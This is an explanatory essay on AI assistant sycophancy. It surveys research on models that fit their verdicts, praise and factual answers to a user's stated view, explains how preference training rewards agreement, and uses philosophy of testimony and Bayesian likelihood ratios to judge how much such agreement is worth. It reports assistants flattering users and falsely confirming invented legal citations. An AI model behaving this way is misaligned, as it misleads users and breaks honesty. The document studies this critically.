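# Relying on an Agreeable AI for Intellectual Discussion: When It Degrades a User's Reasoning

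## What sycophancy is and what it means to rely on an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained to hold a conversation and answer questions. People use them to look things up and to think through ideas, for example by trying out an argument, hearing objections to it, or finding out whether a draft is any good. Assistants tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant can still be useful in an intellectual discussion, but it can also make a user more confident in a view without bringing them closer to the truth. During the conversation, the user can't easily tell which is happening.

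In an invented example, a user writes that voting should be compulsory because governments neglect people who do not vote. The assistant replies that this is a sharp argument and that it settles the matter against voluntary voting. In a separate conversation, a second user writes that voting should stay voluntary because a vote cast to avoid a fine does not show what the voter wants. The assistant calls this argument sharp too, and says it settles the matter against compulsion. The assistant could fairly praise both arguments, but they cannot both settle the question. Its verdict on the same question changed with the user, and neither user could have noticed, because each saw only one conversation.

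Researchers have documented sycophancy in real models. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes models that clear both parties to a quarrel of blame when given each side's account, which requires inconsistent moral judgements. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants for a milder form. They asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and varied one sentence in which the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, or to have written it. The assistants commented more warmly on the same text when the user liked it and more coldly when the user disliked it. Those models are long out of date, and current ones differ sharply in how sycophantic they are.

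### Where agreement becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, more than any evidence the user has given justifies. The user's stance is the view that a message expresses or implies. The wording of a question can imply a stance, as when someone asks why so-called experts lie about climate change (an example from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*).

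An assistant can shift its answer only partway towards the user's view. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail and whose boss is convinced that it will close. The employee tells the boss that it might not work out but there is still hope. The employee has moved towards the boss's view, without fully agreeing, only because the boss holds it. A test that counts only outright reversals would miss this reply.

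Experts disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 researchers, about 94% of whom called sycophancy a significant problem. The researchers mostly accepted that an assistant can be sycophantic towards a user's position, even when it only frames the evidence selectively. They reliably recognised open flattery and unearned praise as sycophancy towards the user as a person, but split over softened feedback and avoided criticism. Tests also measure different kinds of sycophancy, and a low score on one kind is weak evidence about another. SycEval, which checks whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while *ELEPHANT* (2025), which measures how far models go to protect a user's self-image, ranked it the least.

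The most usable boundary comes from Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. On their rule a reply is sycophantic only if three conditions hold together:

1. The user gives a cue, which may be a belief, a preference, an assumption or a self-image, stated or implied.
2. The reply shifts towards the cue, whether by agreeing, by praising without grounds or by carrying on as if a doubtful premise were true.
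3. The shift costs the reply some of its epistemic integrity, meaning its grounding in evidence and its readiness to correct the user.

The third condition concerns six possible faults in a reply. The reply may become less accurate, leave a premise unexamined, express more certainty than the evidence allows, abandon its own line of reasoning, drop a needed correction, or omit alternatives that a balanced answer would include. A reply can be sycophantic without containing a false sentence. In one of the paper's examples, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply names some strengths and suggests checking whether the introduction motivates the problem before deciding. Another agrees that the advisor is probably too cautious and advises against spending much time on revision. Both replies are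 friendly, but only the second is sycophantic, because it treats an open question as settled when nothing in the conversation supports that.

Three annotators applied the rule to 48 invented exchanges and reached an agreement score of 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed most on the loss of integrity and least, at 0.46, on whether the user had given a cue. Two of the three had helped write the rule, so people new to it would probably agree somewhat less. An ordinary user will find a "shift" harder to identify, because it is a difference from what the assistant would have answered without the cue, and the user never sees that other answer. For example, an assistant that tells everyone their introduction is ready judges introductions badly, but it is not fitting its answer to this user's stance.

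### Courtesy, sympathy and changing one's mind

Politeness, warmth and honest agreement are not sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a team lead whose colleague has missed a deadline. The lead is frustrated, suspects that the delay was deliberate, and wants help drafting a complaint. An assistant can acknowledge the frustration while pointing out that a missed deadline does not prove intent. If the lead then demands that the assistant take their side, and it starts calling the delay deliberate, it has yielded to pressure. But if the lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to withholding the work, the same change of view is justified by evidence, and refusing to make it would also be a fault. *FIGS* scores sympathy separately from sycophancy because a model that stops yielding can become cold and dismissive while its sycophancy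 score improves.

A user's word is often evidence, since a person who reports what happened in their own laboratory knows more about it than the assistant does. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that models are sycophantic about facts because they treat the user's claim as evidence but give it too much weight. They took multiple-choice questions that four current models answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made it. The models followed the claim most often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, less often when it came from the user, and least often when it came from a neutral third party. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which is evidence against the view that they agree in order to please whoever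 is watching.

Their results also suggest that an assistant's refusal to change its answer may reflect stubbornness rather than good judgement. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also accepted a credible source's suggestion far less often (27% against 98%), even though half of the suggestions in that comparison were correct. A correct answer does not rule out sycophancy either. *BASIL* (2025), which compares models' shifts of belief with what probability theory requires, found that sycophancy sometimes pushes a stubborn model towards the right degree of belief by accident.

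### Why training rewards agreement

The standard explanation for sycophancy starts with human ratings. Developers show people pairs of replies and ask which is better, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters may prefer the reply that seems kinder to the user, or they may share the user's mistake. In either case, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, which trains the assistant to agree. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 such pairs and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose, though people also favoured truthful replies. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 is consistent with this explanation.

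In 2026, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia made this explanation more exact and narrower by showing how training magnifies a small preference. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose an assistant endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its replies, and agreeing replies receive on average twice the weight of correcting ones. The share of agreeing replies rises to (0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), or one third. A starting share of 1% would rise only to about 2%, so training adds little sycophancy where the assistant already rarely endorses the false belief. When they scored replies with public reward models, agreeing replies scored higher on average than correcting ones for roughly 30–40% of prompts that contained a false belief. For the other prompts, correcting replies scored higher, and selecting high-scoring replies made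 sycophancy rarer.

Raters like agreement less than the explanation suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of that preference came from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, however, the margin reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between models, while it was slightly negative in a collection designed to capture diverse values. The paper also found that AI judges used in place of human raters can encourage agreement. One automatically written grading guide for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Placing a profile of the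 user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training contributes most to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that sycophancy is largely in place before preference training begins, after the model has learned from general text and sample answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that it rises markedly during preference training in the open model OLMo-3-7B, under every method tried that contrasts a better reply with a worse one. Filtering out up to 60,000 training examples had only weak effects. The answer may well differ between models. Either way, cleaning up human ratings alone is unlikely to eliminate sycophancy.

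### What a user relies on

In philosophy, *testimony* is what someone or something tells us, taken as a reason to believe it. A user who believes a date because the assistant gave it relies on testimony, while one who checks a proof line by line hardly relies on it at all. *Warranted trust* is trust backed by good reason to think the source reliable on the question at hand. An assistant may deserve trust about French grammar but none about whether the user's novel is good. Feeling trust is a poor guide to whether it is warranted. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model trusted it more than others trusted a model that did not simply affirm them.

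*Epistemic autonomy* means governing one's beliefs by one's own reasoning, including deciding when to defer to others, so a patient who carefully chooses a good cardiologist and takes her advice is still autonomous. Someone who lets an assistant settle every question because the conversation is pleasant gives up some autonomy, even if the answers happen to be right.

How much a user must take an assistant's word depends on what they want from the discussion. If they want facts, a sycophantic assistant can harm them by confirming a mistake, which they can often catch by checking another source. Arguments require even less trust in one respect, because the user can inspect each reason, but the user still relies on the assistant to choose which reasons to present. An assistant can give five sound reasons for the user's side and leave out two better ones for the other, and the user can check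 all five without noticing a problem. The form of the request also matters. Botas and colleagues found that every model they tested was more likely to go along with a doubtful claim when the user assigned a task built on it than when the user discussed the claim itself, so asking an assistant to write up a case is a poor way to find out whether the case is sound.

Criticism depends on trust in a less obvious way. When an assistant raises no serious objection, the user naturally concludes that there is none, and that conclusion is only as reliable as the assistant's willingness to object. The user needs to trust the assistant most when it judges their own work. A verdict such as "This is ready to publish" gives the user no reasoning to check, and their own work is the subject on which the assistant can most easily tell what they hope to hear.

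An assistant that does well in one of these roles may do badly in another. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad disabled the small set of weights that supported sycophancy about facts in two open models. They found no consistent evidence that the same weights also supported inflated feedback or the validation of users' moral views. A user who has seen an assistant correct dates and formulas has learned little about how it will judge an essay.

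### What it means for reasoning to get worse

Reasoning can degrade in several ways, the most direct being that confidence rises without accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how this can happen even to an unbiased user who reasons impeccably. The user shares a hypothesis, and the assistant returns examples chosen to fit it. Because the user is wrong about how the examples were chosen, they count each one as fresh evidence and grow more confident, although the examples carry no new information about the world. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, summarises experiments in which people became surer of their political views after talking to a chatbot instructed to validate them. However, political attitudes have no agreed correct answers, so greater certainty about them does not by itself show a loss of accuracy.

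A user may also search less widely, considering fewer explanations or consulting fewer sources before settling on a view. Considering fewer objections is a separate fault, since a person can search widely while looking only for support. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model's responses mentioned the other party to a conflict, and that party's point of view, less often than the comparison model's did. This analysis was exploratory and covered only the models' responses, not what users went on to consider for themselves.

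The remaining kinds of damage affect the person more than they affect any one belief. A writer who hears that every draft is excellent may misjudge their ability. Someone who always has an assistant look for flaws gets less practice at finding them.

A user can do well on some of these and badly on others. A student who hands every proof to an accurate assistant that is never sycophantic may end up with true beliefs, held with the right degree of confidence, but lose the ability to write proofs. A user who asks for objections and weighs each one carefully may still overrate their own prose. If the assistant praises a user who happens to be right, that user ends the conversation more confident and still correct, but has heard no objection and would have received the same praise if mistaken.

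## Checking whether the conditions for trusting a source are met

Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about when it is reasonable to believe what someone says. Reductionists hold that hearers need their own reasons to think the speaker is reliable, while anti-reductionists hold that hearers may believe a speaker unless something counts against doing so. The two theories have nearly the same implications for a user who knows that an assistant is sycophantic, and differ most for a user who has never heard of sycophancy.

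### Two theories of testimony

David Hume gave the classic statement of reductionism in *Of Miracles* (1748). He argued that people believe witnesses only because experience has taught them that facts usually match what witnesses report. If people had weak memories, no inclination to truth and no shame when caught lying, nobody would trust their word. He thought trust should also vary with the kind of report, because experience shows that some kinds are almost always accurate and others only sometimes are. Hume was suspicious of witnesses who contradict each other, who insist too forcefully, or who "have an interest in what they affirm".

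The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states the modern version as two conditions on justified belief. The hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is a reason that cancels the justification for believing a claim or trusting a source, and it is undefeated if nothing cancels it in turn.

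Reductionists disagree about what the positive reasons have to show. Global reductionists want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could gather them, because no one has time to verify enough history, medicine and biology personally, and checking one speaker's word against another's is circular. Testimony also varies too much in reliability to be judged as a whole. Friends, for example, are usually reliable about the music they like and often less reliable about politics. Local reductionists ask only for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Critics reply that even this demands too much, because it seems to prevent a three-year-old from learning from a parent, or a traveller from believing a stranger who says the hotel is three blocks away.

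Anti-reductionism goes back to Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's. *Reid on Testimony and Perception* (1985) explains that Reid defended testimony by comparing it with the senses. He argued that both are fallible and that people should trust both until they have a reason not to. Coady and Tyler Burge are modern defenders of the view. Burge's Acceptance Principle entitles people to accept as true anything intelligible that is presented to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons against it. He thinks intelligible speech indicates a rational source, and that a rational source is normally a source of truth.

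Critics say that this permits gullibility. In an example by Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt the report or to believe it, and believing it seems irrational. Some philosophers therefore combine the two theories. On one view, the hearer needs only modest reasons for trust, but the speaker must actually be reliable.

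Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, leaves the dispute open, because what a hearer learns about a speaker matters on either theory. If a stranger in the street states a difficult mathematical proposition, the hearer has more reason to accept it if the stranger is a mathematics professor than if the stranger is a nine-year-old. In another example, a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears someone call out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver then looks up, sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, and loses any justification for believing the descriptions.

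Learning that an assistant is sycophantic is like noticing that someone who is telling you about passing cars is blindfolded. A local reductionist needs a reason to think that this particular reply is reliable, and agreement from an assistant that tends to agree provides little. An anti-reductionist may believe the reply by default, but now has a defeater, a reason to doubt it. Unlike the blindfolded speaker, who sees no cars, most sycophantic assistants still answer partly on the merits, so the defeater weakens the user's justification without always destroying it. It also applies only to replies that the user's stance could have influenced. If the user asks for the capital of Mongolia without hinting at an answer, the assistant has no stance to match.

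### Whether an assistant can testify

A user can take an assistant's answer as a reason to believe something, and in that broad sense the answer is testimony. But according to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, most philosophical accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, adds that knowledge normally requires belief, and that sincerity depends on how a speaker's words relate to their beliefs. A chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it can't be sincere. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe language models as systems that continue text in likely ways and produce true and false sentences by the same process. People can still measure how often those sentences are true.

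The usual reply is that people can reasonably rely on things that have no beliefs. Magnus himself believes a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock, and people rely on thermometers, which can't be sincere or insincere. On this view, reliability is enough, and whether an assistant really testifies is a question of classification.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that language models can pass on information reliably, and that this gives a user's belief one kind of justification. But Hila argues that they cannot supply reflective justification, in which a person grasps the reasons for a belief. Hila reserves the word "knowledge" for beliefs with reflective justification, which is stricter than ordinary usage, but the distinction matters for intellectual discussion under either definition. A user who asks for the boiling point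 of ethanol needs only a reliable answer, but one who wants to think through compulsory voting mostly wants to understand the reasons, which a correct verdict alone does not provide.

Bell suggests treating assistants as if they were human testifiers, much as scientists use models, and checking whether the two are alike in the ways that matter. A courtier is a good model for a sycophantic assistant because the praise each gives depends on who is listening. We can see this without deciding whether the assistant wants favour, as a courtier does.

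The dispute does affect whether users may believe an assistant by default. Burge permits this because intelligible speech normally comes from a rational source. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, argue that a chatbot's output looks like testimony but has no such source, so users who apply Burge's rule to it will trust it too readily. Users who look for positive reasons are only slightly safer, because they may count a smooth and confident manner as a reason. If an assistant is more like an instrument than a speaker, even an anti-reductionist should want evidence that it works, gathered in the conditions in which people use it. A thermometer whose reading drifted towards the temperature its owner expected would seem accurate when tested by someone who expected no particular reading.

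### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice can decide, without becoming an expert, which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Heersmink and colleagues think checks like these are a good starting point for chatbots, but that secrecy and complexity make them hard to apply. Developers don't fully disclose their training data, so users can't tell which subjects it covers well. Even specialists struggle to explain why a prompt produced a particular reply. Sycophancy makes the checks harder still, and it damages some of the five kinds of evidence much more than others.

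An expert's argument can justify a conclusion directly or indirectly. In direct argumentative justification, the hearer has good reason to accept the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. Indirect argumentative justification comes from how the speaker performs. Suppose one expert rebuts all of her opponent's evidence, and the opponent rebuts none of hers. A novice who can't judge the rebuttals may still infer that she knows more and is therefore more likely to be right, because her greater knowledge would best explain how the debate went.

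Sycophancy leaves direct justification largely intact, except that it can influence which arguments the assistant presents. But many premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot check them from personal knowledge. When an assistant writes that most historians now accept a certain explanation, the user is taking its word for that premise, even though the reply looks like an argument.

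Indirect justification works much less well. In a discussion with an assistant, the user is usually one of the debaters. Suppose the assistant raises an objection, the user answers it, and the assistant concedes that the answer is good. By Goldman's measure, the user is winning. But if the assistant tends to concede however the user answers, its concession is not evidence that the answer was good.

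Goldman is also wary of judging expertise by how quickly and smoothly someone responds. Ready answers may show that an expert has already thought about the objections, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it. Fluency is even weaker evidence in an assistant. Magnus points out that people who learn to talk like physicists usually learn some physics along the way, but that this link fails for language models because they learn to reproduce the style directly. An assistant is articulate even about subjects it handles badly, so users can't judge from its fluency how well it handles a subject.

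The agreement of other experts helps only if they reached their opinions with some independence, so a guru's followers add no support by agreeing with the guru. Magnus finds that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than consulting one once. Sycophancy also contributes to this, because when a user pastes the same message into three assistants, the view it expresses can lead all three to agree. A textbook or journal article doesn't have this problem, because its author never heard the user's view.

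Users can still partly rely on appraisals and credentials to check an AI assistant. Heersmink and colleagues report that ChatGPT passed legal and medical exams, and that GPT-4 outperformed most human candidates. Magnus doubts that a chatbot could be an authority, because it has only a model of what people write and no independent model of the world. However, his examples came from the ChatGPT of 2023, and current assistants are far more capable. A bigger problem is that exam questions normally don't hint at the answer the examiner hopes for, so a high score shows how well an assistant does when it has no stance to match. An appraisal of sycophancy itself would be more useful, but it has to cover the relevant kind of sycophancy and the version in use, since developers keep changing their models.

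Evidence of interests and biases remains the most useful kind when an assistant is sycophantic, because sycophancy is itself a bias. Goldman stresses that interests can distort even a sincere expert's opinion. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An assistant has no stake in whether voting is compulsory, but training that rewards agreement can bias its answers just as a stake would. Unlike a drug company's bias, which always favours its own drug, the assistant's bias changes direction with the user. This makes it hard for outsiders to notice, but users can tell which way it runs because they know their own views. They therefore have a reason to discount the assistant's agreement that does not apply to its objections.

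Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't evaluate an astronomer's prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day, but anyone there on that day can see whether it was right. A novice can likewise see that a mechanic's repair worked without understanding it. Such successes are strong evidence of expertise because the expert had to pick one answer out of a great many, so a lucky guess was unlikely. Users can build a similar record for an AI by checking whether its code runs or its directions lead to the right street. Its verdict that an essay's argument works is harder to check, because often no later event shows whether it was right. The verdict is also close to a yes-or-no answer, so even a guess has a fair chance of being right.

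### A track record that changes with the user's view

An assistant can be reliable on neutral questions and unreliable once the user has stated an opinion. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found this in the models they tested when a user suggested a wrong answer. A record of the models' answers without such a suggestion would have been evidence only of their reliability on neutral questions.

Hume's version of reductionism already allows for this, since he matched trust to the kind of report. "Answers from this assistant" is too broad a category, just as "testimony" is. The user needs to know how often the assistant is right after it has been told the user's view, especially when that view is wrong. Users most need the assistant to be reliable when they are mistaken, since they lose little if it agrees with a correct view for a bad reason.

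People often test a source on subjects they know and, if it does well, trust it on subjects they don't. Magnus calls this calibration. It works for ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if their reliability ended exactly where the user's knowledge does. Magnus shows that it can fail for chatbots, using the example of the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a little-known label from the philosophy of science. When he asked ChatGPT about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it answered that it had no information. When he first discussed a related and much better-known argument, ChatGPT often described that argument well and then gave a badly wrong account of the thesis. Its good answer about the familiar argument didn't show that it would be right about the thesis, and discussing that argument first made a false answer more likely.

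A sycophantic assistant may be least reliable on the subjects the user knows least about, because its answers follow the user's views. In an invented and extreme case, an assistant always agrees with a user who states a view before each question. The user answers 48 of 50 questions correctly in their own field and 25 of 50 in an unfamiliar one, so the assistant does too. If the user checked its answers against their own knowledge, they would give it a perfect score in the familiar field, because they would not notice the two mistakes they share with it. They would then trust it in a field where half its answers are wrong. Asked the same questions with no view attached, the assistant might have got 45 of 50 right in both fields. Real assistants don't always agree with the user, so the effect is weaker in practice, but in the same direction.

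The same problem affects two simpler checks. Heersmink and colleagues suggest that users ask whether a reply is consistent with what they already know. Magnus thinks that implausible content is a good reason to reject a chatbot's claim, but that plausible content is a poor reason to accept one, because a chatbot doesn't mark whether it is asserting or guessing. A sycophantic reply easily passes both checks because it was fitted to what the user already believes.

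A useful track record must therefore include cases in which the user stated a view, the assistant responded, and evidence other than the user's opinion later showed who was right. In some of these cases, the user must have been wrong. Few people keep such a record. Users can avoid the problem when looking up facts by asking only neutral questions, but this is much harder in an intellectual discussion, where they can hardly hide what they think while working through their own argument.

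### Trust and trustworthiness

Heersmink and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. They trace unwarranted trust to two features of conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot's use of "I" and its apt replies encourage people to treat it as something like a person, and the exchange flows so easily that users focus on the task and stop thinking about the tool. Their account is more a philosophical analysis than a measurement of users, and they expect the effect to vary with a user's knowledge and habits.

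An obvious mistake can make a user pause. In early 2023, ChatGPT told one of the paper's authors that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa in 1815. Anyone who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 would stop and perhaps start to doubt the other answers. Sycophantic mistakes rarely have this effect, because when the assistant confirms a user's false belief, the reply looks correct to the only person reading it.

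Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, build on a common view in philosophy that a trustworthy source must be both competent and responsive to its audience's needs. A sycophantic assistant adapts to what each user wants to hear, which may make it seem highly responsive, but users need a way to tell whether to rely on its answers.

They turn the two requirements into three conditions. The system must communicate the limits of its competence, let users inspect and challenge the basis of an answer, and treat users as people whose knowledge counts. Doing well on one does not make up for failing another. The system must also keep communicating its limits throughout the conversation, including when a user asks for confirmation. They illustrate this with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers submitted a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT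 had invented. When one of the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. A better first answer would not have been enough if ChatGPT still gave false reassurance when asked.

Karnatak and colleagues also report a test, IatroBench, in which reliability depended on who was asking. It presented the same medical facts in 22 scenarios, either as a patient's question or as a physician's consultation. Across the five models compared, guidance was more complete when the question came from a physician. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a dose of medication, while a patient with the same problem received only a generic referral. The models were responding to the user's role rather than to an opinion, so this is not evidence of sycophancy. But it shows that a model's track record with one kind of user may not hold for another.

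The framework offers principles but no scoring method, and it does not specify how much of each condition is enough. It is most useful here because it evaluates a particular user's reliance on a particular answer in context. An overall judgement of an assistant would average together conditions that a user needs to consider separately.

### Checking one case under each theory

In an invented case, a history teacher has used an assistant for a year to translate Latin. She reads the language slowly but well, and she has checked dozens of the translations and found them accurate. She has also read that assistants tend to agree with their users. She now uploads an essay arguing that unequal land ownership brought down the Roman Republic, writes that she is convinced of this, and asks whether the argument succeeds. The assistant replies that it does and adds two more reasons in its favour. In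 the same conversation, it translates a passage from the historian Sallust that is unrelated to her thesis.

A local reductionist would let her accept the translation, because her reasons for trusting it come from her own reading of Latin, not from someone else's word, and concern the same kind of task. But a year of good translations is little evidence of how well the assistant judges essays, and even less of how well it judges them after the writer has announced her conclusion. She has no positive reason to think its verdict on the essay is reliable, and what she has read about sycophancy counts against it. She should not accept on the assistant's word that the argument succeeds.

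If an assistant's replies count as testimony, an anti-reductionist would let her believe both the translation and the verdict by default. She has no defeater for the translation, but she has one for the verdict, because she told the assistant what she thought and knows that assistants tend to agree. She could regain her justification by removing that defeater, for example with good evidence that this assistant gives the same verdict on an essay whatever its writer says about it. Without that, she too should not accept the verdict on the assistant's word.

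Suppose a colleague with the same history of checked translations receives the same reply but has never heard of sycophancy. A local reductionist would still say he lacks a positive reason to believe the verdict. A simple anti-reductionist would say he may believe it because he has no defeater. Some anti-reductionists also require hearers to watch for signs of trouble, and they would object if the assistant had praised each of his last ten drafts and he had not become suspicious. On the combined view that requires the speaker to actually be reliable, his belief could be unjustified through no fault of his own.

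The teacher can still consider the two further reasons. If she can verify them and see that they support her thesis, they give her direct justification for it, though the assistant may have left out opposing reasons. If the assistant had instead objected that her essay ignores soldiers' loyalty to the generals who rewarded them, its tendency to agree would be no reason to dismiss the objection. She could look for evidence of that loyalty in the Latin sources herself.

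## Calculating what an assistant's agreement is worth

A user who knows that an assistant tends to agree has reason to discount its agreement, though not necessarily to ignore it. How much to discount it depends mainly on how often the assistant would agree if the user were wrong. With a rough estimate of that rate, the user can calculate how much the assistant's agreement should change their confidence.

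### Credence, odds and the likelihood ratio

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Odds express a credence as a ratio, comparing how likely the claim is to be true with how likely it is to be false. Someone with a credence of 0.25 that a neighbour is at home thinks she is three times as likely to be out, so their odds that she is home are 1 to 3.

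Now suppose her kitchen light is on. It is on 90% of the evenings when she is home and 15% of the evenings when she is out, so it is six times as likely to be on if she is home as if she is out. Six is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true as if it is false. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Odds of 1 to 3 become 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, which is a credence of about 0.67.

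Statisticians call the 90% figure a likelihood, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls unfortunate. People easily confuse that figure with the probability that the neighbour is home given that the light is on, which is only 67%.

If a timer switches her light on every evening, the light will be on whether or not she is home. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so seeing the light should not change anyone's credence that she is home.

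### The guru and the followers

Goldman uses likelihood ratios to work out when a second person's agreement adds anything to the first person's opinion. He imagines a guru whose slavish followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice learns that the guru believes some claim, and then that a follower believes it too. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is the guru's own ratio multiplied by this one:

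(chance that the follower believes the claim, if the guru does and it is true) / (chance that the follower believes the claim, if the guru does and it is false)

For a slavish follower, both chances are 1, so the novice multiplies by 1 and gains nothing, even with a thousand more such followers. They are all as reliable as the guru because they hold the same beliefs, but their agreement adds no evidence for someone who already knows what the guru thinks.

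Goldman also applies the argument to a follower who adopts the guru's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%. If the figure is the same for true and false claims, the two chances still cancel, and Goldman calls the follower a non-discriminating reflector. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, gives the example of a student who rolls a die before each exam question, copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, and writes the opposite if he does. His disagreements can look like independence, but the die alone determines when they occur. An assistant that sometimes contradicted its users at random would be no more informative than one that always agreed.

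A user who discusses a view with an assistant is in the guru's position. Their credence already reflects their own opinion, so if the assistant would endorse that opinion equally often whether it was true or false, its agreement gives them no new evidence.

A second believer's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to share the first believer's belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second believer may reach the belief independently, for example through a different experiment. Or they may start from the first believer's reasons, look for objections the first believer never considered, and find that they fail. A user who pastes an argument into a chat usually hopes the assistant will check it in this second way.

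According to Barnett, if someone could have predicted with certainty that two people would agree, their agreement is worth no more than one opinion. When one person persuades another with an argument, Barnett asks how likely the second person was to accept it if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. A user can ask the same questions about an assistant before sending it an argument.

### An assistant that echoes some of the time

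Most assistants fall somewhere between always agreeing with the user and judging claims independently. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) opens with two illustrative conversations about intermittent fasting. One user suggests that the evidence for it is strong, the other suggests that it is mostly a fad, and the assistant tells each user that they are right. Suppose the second user starts at even odds on her claim that fasting does nothing that ordinary dieting doesn't.

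Suppose also that the assistant judges such claims correctly 80% of the time when it answers on the merits, but that with probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives the reply that matches her stance. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses the same symbol in simulations of whole conversations, where a higher π led more simulated users to become confident in false beliefs.

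If her claim is true, the assistant agrees whenever it echoes her and in 80% of the remaining cases. If her claim is false, it agrees whenever it echoes her and in 20% of the remaining cases. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is therefore:

(π + 0.8(1 − π)) / (π + 0.2(1 − π))

With π at 0.6, the numerator is 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and the denominator is 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68, so the ratio is about 1.35. If she starts from even odds, her credence should rise to 0.575.

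| Sycophancy rate (π) | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Credence after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 86% | 44% | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 92% | 68% | 1.35 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 92% | 1.07 | 0.516 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

Even a moderate sycophancy rate of 0.3 halves the ratio. Echoing the user adds little agreement with true claims, because the assistant would have agreed with most of them anyway. Most of the extra agreement is therefore with false claims.

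A real user won't know π, and measured rates vary with the model and the kind of question. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that π is 0 or 0.9. For a single reply she can use the average, 0.45, which gives a ratio of about 1.6 and raises her credence in her claim about fasting from 0.5 to 0.61. The reply is also evidence about the assistant. When she starts at even odds on her claim, an assistant with π at 0.9 would agree with her 95% of the time and one with π at 0 would agree 50% of the time. After one agreement, she should therefore think it about 66% likely that her assistant is the sycophantic one, up from 50%, which is a larger change than the one in her belief about fasting.

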